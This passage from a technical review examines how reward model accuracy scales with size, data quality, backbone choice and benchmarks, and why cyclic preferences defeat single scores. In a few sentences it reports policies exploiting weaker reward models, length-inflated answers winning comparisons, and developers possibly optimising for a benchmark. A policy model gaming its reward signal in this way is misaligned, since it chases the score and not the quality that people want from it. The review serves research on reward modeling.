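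The training runs support the idea that larger models rely less on style. On held-out forum pairs, the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did, but this correlation tended to weaken as the models grew and saw more data. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer answer and 57% on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Later training raised the 57% and left the 82% roughly stable. Preferring longer answers is an easy rule to learn from comparisons because, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a label records which response won but not which qualities decided it.

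The team also used the reward models for best-of-256 sampling from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had an AI judge score the chosen responses. The larger reward model chose shorter responses. It clearly beat the smaller one on Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, with or without style control. On AlpacaEval, the judge is instructed only to find the best output from a human perspective. Scores there followed length so closely that the two reward models were hard to tell apart until the researchers controlled for length. The measured benefit of a larger reward model can therefore depend on the judge's instructions.

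Style explains only part of the result, because performance on the subjective tests did not improve with more forum data even after style control. Wang and colleagues leave the reason as an open question, but their later experiments allow a rough estimate of how much improvement style was masking. They trained reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three ordinary preference datasets, without the forum votes. The table shows how much more accurate the larger model was on the Chatbot Arena votes.

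| Training data | Gain without style control | Gain with style control |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 0.2 points | 1.4 points |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |

Controlling for style increased the measured benefit of the larger model by about one point on the smallest dataset and not at all on the largest. All the gains were still small for a model ten times the size.

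### Do noisy labels hide the gain?

Alternatively, larger models may judge subjective quality better, but noisy test labels hide the improvement. Wang and colleagues found noisy labels in the Chatbot Arena votes, including a vote for an incorrect proof over a correct one. *Llama 2* (2023) found that reward models were more accurate on pairs where annotators considered one response significantly better than on pairs where they saw a negligible difference. Near-ties therefore make any improvement harder to detect.

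A simple calculation limits how much noise could be hiding. Suppose each test label has a probability q of matching the preference a perfect reward model would predict. A reward model that is right about a share t of the pairs will then have a measured accuracy of

t · q + (1 − t) · (1 − q).

The accuracy ceiling is then q, and the measured improvement is the real one multiplied by 2q − 1. The team's best model scored 68.9% on the Chatbot Arena votes, so q must be at least about 0.689 and the multiplier at least 0.38. The models trained on the largest dataset differed by 2.0 points on those votes, so the real gain could be at most about 5 points. The same two models differed by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of specialist knowledge, so evenly spread noise alone can't explain the gap between the two tests.

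The calculation assumes every label is equally unreliable. If the larger model's advantage is mostly on the closest comparisons, where people disagree most, noise could hide more than 5 points.

A reward model that becomes overconfident with training has a higher loss on contested pairs even if its choices stay the same, so it could appear to get worse. But fitting α rescales the scores, which largely corrects for overconfidence, and even then there was no trend with more data.

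The loss on HelpSteer2 also didn't improve with more forum data, which is hard to explain by either noisy labels or style. HelpSteer2's labels should be less noisy than casual votes, because its annotators followed written guidelines, several people judged each item, and the dataset's makers used agreement between them to control quality. Style control barely affected the results. A third possibility is that people who vote on StackExchange and people who rate chatbot replies want different things, beyond length and formatting. A reward model could then keep getting better at predicting the forum's preferences without getting better at predicting anyone else's. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar.

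The other sweeps fit this third explanation best. In the summarisation, WebGPT and Anthropic projects, reward models were trained and tested on the same kind of human judgement, and accuracy rose with size even though the labels were noisy. On the Anthropic project, crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. *Cheems* (2025) found substantial gains from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on Chinese-language preferences, also with similarly made training and test labels. However, *Cheems* removed contradictions from the test by merging responses into a tie where annotators' choices formed a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It is therefore hard to say how much of the trend came from cleaner labels and how much from the match between training and test. The test also includes reasoning problems, so it doesn't measure taste alone.

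The 2.0-point gain on the Chatbot Arena votes also looks less surprising beside the earlier results. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters is 3.4 doublings, so the gain is about 0.6 points per doubling, close to the 0.5 that the Anthropic formula gives. *WorldPM* is therefore weak evidence that larger models predict subjective preferences no better than smaller ones, and better evidence that millions of votes from one community are a poor substitute for judgements from the people a reward model is supposed to represent.

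### Noise in the training data

Noisy training labels could also prevent a large model from learning what it has the capacity to learn. The evidence suggests that they slow learning without removing the benefit of size. Aouad and colleagues found that the quality of the responses their proxies selected grew with the amount of data in the same way whether the labels were noisy or strictly followed the gold model's ranking. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped labels in a dataset of human preferences. To halve the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, they had to swap 16% of labels for a small DeBERTa model and 33% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. The larger model was more robust, but the two also differ in architecture.

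If noise in the training labels were hiding a large benefit from size, removing it should widen the gap in accuracy between small and large models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) allows a limited check of this, across only one doubling of size. With ordinary training on noisy labels, the mean squared error was 0.087 for a 7-billion-parameter reward model and 0.083 for a 14-billion-parameter one. With a training method designed to discount unreliable labels, the errors were 0.066 and 0.061. The method reduced error far more than doubling the size did, but the gap between the two sizes hardly changed.

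Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the forum data, using two strong reward models to discard pairs where the votes conflicted with the models' scores. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs that passed both filters predicted the Chatbot Arena votes with 63.6% accuracy, against 63.1% without filtering. Models trained only on the pairs that one filter had rejected scored far below chance. They took this as a sign that the rejected votes reflected real but opposite preferences. But the filter had selected those pairs because their votes contradicted its scores, so training on them would have taught the opposite of the filter's preferences even if the votes had been random. The result therefore doesn't show whether the rejected votes were noise or real disagreement.

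### Which preferences need a larger model?

Comparing the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters shows most clearly where size matters, because both come from the same family and were trained on the same 800,000 pairs from the RLHFlow dataset. All figures below include style control.

| What the test measures | 7 billion | 72 billion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0% | 79.0% | 11.1 |
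| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 76.6% | 87.8% | 11.3 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 79.0% | 79.4% | 0.4 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 75.1% | 82.3% | 7.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 62.5% | 5.2 |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 62.1% | 64.3% | 2.2 |
| Off-topic or incorrect responses (OffsetBias) | 83.4% | 87.9% | 4.5 |
| Human votes (Chatbot Arena) | 66.2% | 68.1% | 2.0 |
| Helpfulness, judged by GPT-4 (RMB) | 78.7% | 79.3% | 0.6 |
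| Harmlessness (RMB) | 62.9% | 60.5% | −2.4 |

Accuracy improves most on questions where judging a response requires knowing or working out the right answer. That knowledge comes mostly from the backbone's pretraining, and larger backbones retain more of it. The gain also depends on how hard it is to tell the responses apart. The two mathematics tests draw their problems from the same collection but use different responses, and accuracy rose 11 points on one and almost none on the other.

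Finer distinctions might also require larger reward models. Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, trained reward models to sort responses into levels of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.5% with the coarsest levels and from 29.1% to 38.2% with the finest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger reward models help more as the task becomes more complex. This is true of the gain in percentage points, but not of the share of mistakes eliminated, which was 58% on the coarse task and 13% on the fine one.

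Larger reward models also lose less accuracy on one goal when a conflicting goal gets more weight. The Anthropic researchers trained models on helpfulness and harmlessness together and varied the weight on harmlessness. Multiplying that weight by ten increased the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

Some benefits of size may not appear in pairwise accuracy at all. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trained reward models to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, a task whose labels contain no human disagreement. For five sizes from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss followed

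loss = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425),

where N is the number of parameters. Each doubling of size cuts this loss by about 3%. After further training on human rankings, versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests. But when the researchers used them to train four different policies, the policies trained with the larger version scored higher on average across 20 benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 3.6 points.

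Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check many mathematics and programming answers with programs, and many factual claims by searching for evidence, so they need reward models less for the judgements where size helps most. Developers still depend on reward models for tone, relevance and other matters of taste, where Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to help more than adding more forum data.

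## Can a small reward model match a large one?

Small reward models have often matched or beaten much larger ones, but the larger models were usually trained on different data or for a broader task. When researchers train several sizes on the same comparisons, the larger ones still tend to do better. In the best-documented cases of a small model matching or beating a large one, the small model made up for its size with cleaner training data, a narrower task, or a large frozen network that did most of the computation.

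### Better comparisons in place of parameters

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a team at Skywork AI tried to improve reward models almost entirely through their training data. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and cut them to 26 million. They then trained seven reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on those pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

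The curation had two stages. In the first, language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good response would need, and how to judge it. Human annotators then picked the better response, following a written protocol. They could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

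The team tested a reward model on these human-verified pairs and used its errors to decide what to label next. If the model gave the correct choice a probability of p, the team searched the unverified pool for k similar pairs, where

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up.

The team added eight new pairs for each pair the model got wrong, and four for each pair it got right with 60% confidence. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The team repeated this process eight times, covering about a million pairs, and humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them.

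The second stage checked the labels on the remaining tens of millions of pairs automatically. A pair kept its label if the label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage, and language models judged the rest. The team also checked the labels with a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. People later judged a sample of the results and agreed with 86% of the labels that the filtering had kept.

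Human judgement accounted for much of the benefit. In a test of the first stage alone, reward models trained on uncurated pairs had an average benchmark score of 72.2. Filtering by a reward model and language models, with no human guidance, raised this to 74.2, and filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0. Data quality also mattered more than volume. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

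The table gives the final models' accuracy in percent, with two earlier reward models for comparison. The average covers seven benchmarks, including two that are not in the table.

| Backbone and size | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena votes | RMB | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 74.5 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
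| Qwen3, 4 billion | 93.4 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 80.6 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 89.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 93.0 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 80.5 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| Earlier Skywork model on Gemma 2, 27 billion | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 69.4 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
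| INF-ORM on Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores nearly as high on average as the earlier 27-billion-parameter model. It beats the larger model most clearly on the best-of-n part of RMB, a benchmark of 49 kinds of real-world requests with preferences based on GPT-4's ratings. It averages 68.8% there across helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 61.5% for the larger model.

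Size still helps within the new series, though. The average for the Qwen3 models rises by 8.4 points from the smallest to the largest, or about 2.2 points per doubling in size. The extra parameters also make the models less sensitive to style. In the hard setting of RM-Bench, one of the two benchmarks missing from the table, the worse response has the more attractive style. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy in this setting rises by 15.3 points, from 54.8% to 70.1%, compared with only 1.6 points in the easy setting.

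Contrary to the trend, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the 4-billion-parameter one by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. This lead could easily be due to chance. All the coding scores are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that the category has only 42 pairs. If so, the smaller model's lead of nearly 5 points on coding comes from two pairs.

### The choice of backbone

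The two 8-billion-parameter models had the same training data, but the one built on Llama 3.1 scores higher than the one built on Qwen3 on all seven benchmarks, with a lead of 6.6 points on JudgeBench. Its average lead of 6.5 points is larger than the gain from increasing the Qwen3 backbone from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

The Skywork team also trained models from other families on its curated data. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 76.3, slightly above a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 at 75.4, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 82.8. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the averages ranged from 75.4 to 85.8.

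No base model family is best in every setting. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, using the small HelpSteer2 dataset. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved the RewardBench score by 3% to 14%, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were consistently better than Llama. With the Skywork data the order was reversed, even on RewardBench, where Llama 3.1 scored 96.4%, Gemma 2 95.0% and Qwen2.5 91.7%. A developer who chooses a base model using someone else's results may therefore choose the wrong one for their own data.

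How much training the backbone has already had also matters. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a new benchmark of the same name to compare reward models built on different versions of Llama 3.1 and trained on the same mixture of preferences.

| Backbone | Average on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after fine-tuning on example answers | 68.2% |
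| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, after fine-tuning on example answers | 72.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1% |

At 8 billion parameters, starting from the Instruct model instead of the pretrained-only one added 7.9 points. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added only 3.3 points for the Instruct models and 4.0 for Tulu. These figures may slightly understate the benefit of size, because the team tried fewer training settings on the 70-billion-parameter models.

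Ahrabian and colleagues found a similar benefit from the first stage of such training, which raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama's RewardBench score from 72.9% to 84.2%. The later stages of Tulu's training lowered the score to 80.2%. Malik and colleagues saw no such drop on their benchmark, so the drop may depend on the reward model's training data or on the benchmark.

Parameter count still helped predict which backbones would work well. Ahrabian and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 30 candidate predictors, and five remained: parameter count and the backbone's scores on two coding tests, a toxicity test and an instruction-following test.

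### One kind of judgement per model

A small reward model can also do well by specialising. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained the TinyRM family from two versions of ModernBERT, with 150 and 400 million parameters. Most reward models process text from left to right, but ModernBERT is bidirectional, so its hidden state for each token can use the words on both sides. Its developers pretrained it to predict tokens they had hidden.

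Pan turned preference judgements into a fill-in-the-blank task. The input contains an instruction, two responses numbered 0 and 1, and a closing sentence with a blank for the number of the better response. This worked much better than adding an ordinary classification head.

Pan also froze the lower layers of the network, to preserve what they had learned about language in general, and in some runs trained the rest with weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation (DoRA). This method is a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions. In place of W, the layer uses

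m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖,

where BA is the usual low-rank correction, dividing by the norm ‖W + BA‖ scales each column to length 1, and m is a trainable list of column lengths. The correction can then change the direction of a column without also changing its length. DoRA clearly improved results on reasoning, but Pan did not test the contribution of each technique separately.

The table compares accuracy on three parts of RewardBench. The specialists are separate models for each part.

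| Reward model | Parameters | Conversation | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM specialists | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| TinyRM specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| TinyRM, one model for all three | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8% | 38.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |

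Pan concludes that TinyRM rivals models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety. The specialist TinyRM slightly beats the 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning, but it makes about 50% more errors on safety and about twice as many on conversation. Pan suggests that ModernBERT, TinyRM's base model, lacks the conversational training most large chat models have had. Some extra training on conversations raised TinyRM's accuracy in that category from 78.8% to 83.9%.

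The single model for all three tasks was 8 to 15 points less accurate than the large specialists, even though it has as many parameters as each of them. On average, even the 150-million-parameter specialists were more accurate. Averaging the specialists' weights did not produce a good general model either. A small network may not have the capacity for all three tasks, but the tasks could also interfere with each other in training.

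The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model isn't like for like, as Pan acknowledges. TinyRM sees both responses at once, while the standard RewardBench procedure scores each one separately. Seeing both makes it easier to spot a difference, but it doesn't give each response a score that can be reused. Choosing the best of 16 responses with a knockout tournament would take 15 comparisons, and the model would have to read two responses for each. RewardBench also acknowledges that its reasoning questions may contain irrelevant clues to the right answer, and a model that sees both responses may find such clues easier to use. The 91.2% reasoning result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

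Specialising has also helped reward models of the usual design. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained reward models for programming with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest scored 78.8% on RM-Bench, against 72.2% for AceCodeRM-7B, which was also built for programming. But when each was used to pick the best of eight programs, AceCodeRM-7B's picks scored 40.5 and the smallest *CodeScaler* model's scored 38.2. Among the *CodeScaler* models, every increase in size improved results on both tests.

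### A small head on a large frozen network

A third approach trains very little but keeps a large backbone. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, left chat models such as the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 unchanged and trained only a small head on the hidden states of a middle layer. To choose what the head sees, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that other researchers had already trained to rewrite each hidden state h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

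h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is how strongly that direction appears. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given response, which makes many of the directions interpretable. For example, one direction that mattered for judging truthfulness was active on text about wrong or untrue remarks.

For each direction, the team measured how often it was active on preferred and on rejected responses, and called the difference its separation. A direction active on 40% of preferred responses and 15% of rejected ones would have a separation of 0.25. They kept the 128 directions with the highest separation and the 128 with the most negative. Taking the inner product of a hidden state with each of these directions gives 256 numbers.

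The head passes those 256 numbers through 512 hidden units and returns a score, so it has about 132,000 weights. It learns how to combine the 256 measurements by training on 1,000 labelled examples per task. The loss penalises it unless the preferred response scores higher by a set margin.

SparseRM had under 1% of the trainable parameters of the reward models it was compared with. It still had the highest accuracy on truthfulness and beat most of them on two safety tests, but further tests with the same backbone suggest that the sparse autoencoder contributed little to these results.

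| Input to the head | General safety | Adversarial safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Even random directions came within 3 points of the selected ones, and giving the head the whole hidden state worked as well as the selected directions or slightly better. Most of the information was evidently in the hidden state already. But when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter data for training a policy, the selected directions improved the final result by 0.3 to 1.2 points over the whole hidden state.

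The backbone must still run on every response, at least up to the layer the head reads (here, layer 31 of 42). SparseRM therefore saves a lot of training but much less memory and computation when it scores responses. Like the rank-1 corrections to PaLM 2, it is evidence that few parameters need to change, but it doesn't show how many a reward model needs in total.

### Are the benchmarks too easy or too familiar?

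A small reward model can look equal to a large one on a saturated benchmark, where most models score near the top. The original RewardBench has this problem. Nearly all of the 40 backbones that Ahrabian and colleagues tested scored 90% to 95% on its easier conversation questions. When the Skywork team compared 31 leading open reward models, a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably come with better results on newer tests. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original benchmark and its successor agreed less closely for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, and suggested that some developers may have optimised for the original.

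This also makes the older large models a weaker comparison than their size implies. According to the Skywork team, 16 of the 20 reward models with the highest RewardBench scores shared a base model or had very similar training data. Scores vary widely even among reward models with the same base model. In the harder version of the probing test by Huo and colleagues, three reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored between 51.8% and 67.7%. A small model that outscores one 27-billion-parameter model may therefore still fall far short of the best possible model of that size.

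Training data that overlaps with the tests would be a more serious problem. The Skywork team removed any training example that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt. A later check looked for matches as short as five, in both prompts and responses, and found no real contamination. Such checks catch copied text but can miss paraphrases, and they don't detect training data that merely comes from the same source as the test. A shared source can help a model's score, as the same team's experiments show. Of nearly 40 public datasets, a collection of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes produced the reward model that best predicted other votes from that site, with 69.4% accuracy, but the same model scored only 57.3% on RMB.

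This kind of similarity may partly explain the new 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score of 77.3% on Chatbot Arena votes. The best WorldPM result, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, was 68.9% on votes from the same site. Better curation could also explain the gap. The Skywork models' results on a private set of human judgements support that explanation. Their agreement with people rose from 71.0% at 1.7 billion parameters to 81.2% for the Llama model, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. But the same company created both the training data and this test.

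### Did large models do the work earlier?

The Skywork team used much larger language models, including Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to label its training data. This labelling made up for some of the capacity that the small reward models lacked. The combined judgements of all the labelling models averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 85.8 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model.

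However, the small models did more than copy the language models that labelled their data. Without human guidance or similar human-labelled examples, those language models agreed with the human-verified labels on only 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With both, they agreed on 93% and 84%. The human annotators also used language models, so the human and model contributions can't be separated precisely.

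The objection matters for estimating cost, because the total cost of building a small reward model should include the large models that labelled its data. But if an 8-billion-parameter network can reproduce most of those models' combined judgement, it has enough capacity to represent that judgement, even if it could not have learned it from raw data. The match is also uneven, as the reward model trailed the labelling models by 7.8 points on JudgeBench and 6.2 on another test of objective correctness, but did better than them on RMB, RM-Bench and Chatbot Arena votes.

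### Results on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a good check on these results because it is harder, mostly uses questions not found in earlier benchmarks, and came out after the Skywork team had done much of its work. A reward model must usually pick one good response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

The 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model, which had appeared to match the earlier 27-billion-parameter one, trails it by 14 points on this test. The 4-billion-parameter model matches the 27-billion-parameter one.

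| What the test measures | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | Earlier model, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 58.2% | 65.8% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| Following precise instructions | 40.0% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 49.1% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics | 71.6% | 72.7% | 73.2% | 77.0% | 67.2% |
| Safety | 84.4% | 89.1% | 92.2% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Staying on topic | 79.4% | 88.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 91.7% |
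| Questions with several right answers | 34.0% | 48.7% | 67.4% | 72.9% | 81.8% |
| Average | 61.3% | 68.3% | 75.5% | 78.2% | 75.3% |

Good data makes up for size on mathematics and following precise instructions, where even the smallest model beats the 27-billion-parameter one. It doesn't make up for size on factual accuracy, probably because a small backbone stores fewer facts. The largest gap is on questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should prefer every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring "red" over "green". The smallest model does this badly, so a policy trained on its scores could learn arbitrary preferences.

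Testing a reward model on a fixed set of responses also cannot show how reliable it will be in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model was easier to exploit there than a 72-billion-parameter one.

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, 8 points higher than the best 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained. Better data evidently improved the score more than nine times the parameters did in this comparison. But the Skywork team, citing cost and practicality, trained no model larger than 8 billion parameters on its curated pairs, so there is no large model trained on equally good data to compare it with. Such a model would probably score higher, since accuracy was still rising with size at 8 billion parameters.

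## Which preferences can a single score not represent at any size?

A standard reward model puts all the responses to a prompt in a single order, the same for everyone, no matter how large its backbone or how good its training data. Some preferences don't fit any single order, either because they are cyclic (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) or because people disagree.

### Why no scores fit a cycle

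Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores that matched these choices would have to meet three conditions:

1. r(A) > r(B), because people prefer A to B.
2. r(B) > r(C), because people prefer B to C. It follows that r(A) > r(C).
3. r(C) > r(A), because people prefer C to A. This contradicts line 2.

The proof makes no assumption about the network that computes the scores, so it holds for a network of any size. Any ranking of the three responses gets at most two of the three comparisons right (67%), and training may not reach that. If 73% of people make the usual choice in each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, and the model then predicts 50% for every pair. Scoring several attributes doesn't help if the model's head adds them into one score, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

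*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if the majority's choices contain no cycle, some set of scores puts every pair in the order the majority prefers. Those scores can still miss the exact percentages, as in the earlier example where 73% of people chose A over B, B over C and A over C.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits such comparisons into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part, which they can't. In the example, the log odds are 1 for A over B, B over C and A over C. The linear part is 2/3 for the first two pairs and 4/3 for the last, so the cyclic part adds 1/3 to the first two and subtracts 1/3 from the last. A cyclic part this small changes the probabilities but not which response is more likely to win each comparison.

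### Comparing vectors instead of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each response a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a score. In the simplest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), and the model computes

s(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, with P(A preferred to B) = σ(s).

This product is antisymmetric (swapping A and B reverses its sign), so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 1.

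To represent a cycle, place three responses evenly around a circle: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Then

- s(A over B) = 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(B over C) = (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- s(C over A) = (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Each response beats the next with a probability of about 70%. The model can also compute a multiplier from the prompt that strengthens or weakens these preferences. If the second number in every vector is fixed at 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

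Longer vectors add up several such products. Zhang and colleagues prove that 2k numbers per response are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among k responses, so the guarantee requires longer vectors as the number of responses grows. Their own models used only two to eight numbers. Models that process two responses together can also represent cycles, but comparing 16 responses this way means processing 120 pairs, while the general preference model processes each response once.

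Two numbers can't represent a cycle together with a response D that beats everything in it. On the circle, each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. D would need A, B and C all within the half-turn ahead of it, but responses that close together can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that vectors of any fixed length fail in this way for some cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

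s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part.

If the cyclic part lies between −1 and 1, giving D a score of 2 and the others 0 puts D ahead of each by at least 1.

### Measured gains

The table compares the three designs on the same two backbones. The figures are percentages, and where a team tried several vector lengths, the table gives the best result.

| Test | Backbone | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
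|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial cycles (Zhang and colleagues) | Gemma, 2 billion | 50.0 to 62.9 | 100 | not tested |
| RewardBench (Zhang and colleagues) | Gemma, 2 billion | 74.9 | 82.3 | not tested |
| RewardBench (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 90.6 | 91.9 | not tested |
| RewardBench 2 (Huang and colleagues) | Gemma, 2 billion | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| RewardBench 2 (Huang and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

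The result on artificial cycles confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about real preferences. Zhang and colleagues built the cycles by switching criteria, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. The models trained for 50 passes on four datasets of 216 to 363 items each. An ordinary reward model could also represent these preferences if the prompt named the criterion, because each criterion would then have its own ranking.

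The gains on RewardBench can't come from representing cycles either, because the benchmark tests separate pairs, and a single score can fit any set of separate pairs. Some other effect of the larger head or its training must explain the gains, which nearly vanished when Huang and colleagues tested the same design on RewardBench 2. The hybrid did slightly better. The team emphasises the hybrid's results on questions with several right answers, but with the 8-billion-parameter backbone it leads there by 1 point. This is probably a difference of one question, since the scores are all multiples of 1/102.

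Cycles also change the goal of training a policy, because no response beats all the others. Researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three responses on the circle, that policy gives each response a third of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four set-ups, combining two sizes of reward model with two training methods. After three rounds, the policies trained with the general preference model won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo than those trained with Bradley–Terry scores in all four set-ups. But once the researchers controlled for response length, the general preference policies won fewer in all four. In one set-up, their responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley–Terry policies. The team suggests that the general preference model may better reward thorough answers,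 but it may just have rewarded long ones.

### Are cycles common, or mostly noise?

Majority preferences can be cyclic even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is called a Condorcet cycle.

If each of three people holds one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, the responses form a cycle in 12 cases out of 216, or about 6%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, under a standard model of how people rank things, at least one cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. Most sets of three can still be consistent. Ten responses contain 120 such sets, and at a 6% rate about seven of them would form cycles.

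Most measured rates of cyclic preferences are for language models acting as judges. On long answers to open-ended questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time.

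Random errors alone could produce these rates. Suppose a judge has a consistent ranking but gets a share e of comparisons wrong, independently of each other. The share of sets that come out cyclic is then

e(1 − e).

An error rate of 5% gives a cycle rate of 4.75%, about the same as GPT-4o's, and an error rate of 19% gives about the same cycle rate as Gemini 2.5's. Two other findings fit this explanation. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, reports that weaker judges produce more cycles. In *ELSPR* (2025), researchers removed the comparisons that caused cycles from a judge's training data. The judge trained on the remaining data was 13.78% less prone to cycles and agreed with people slightly more often.

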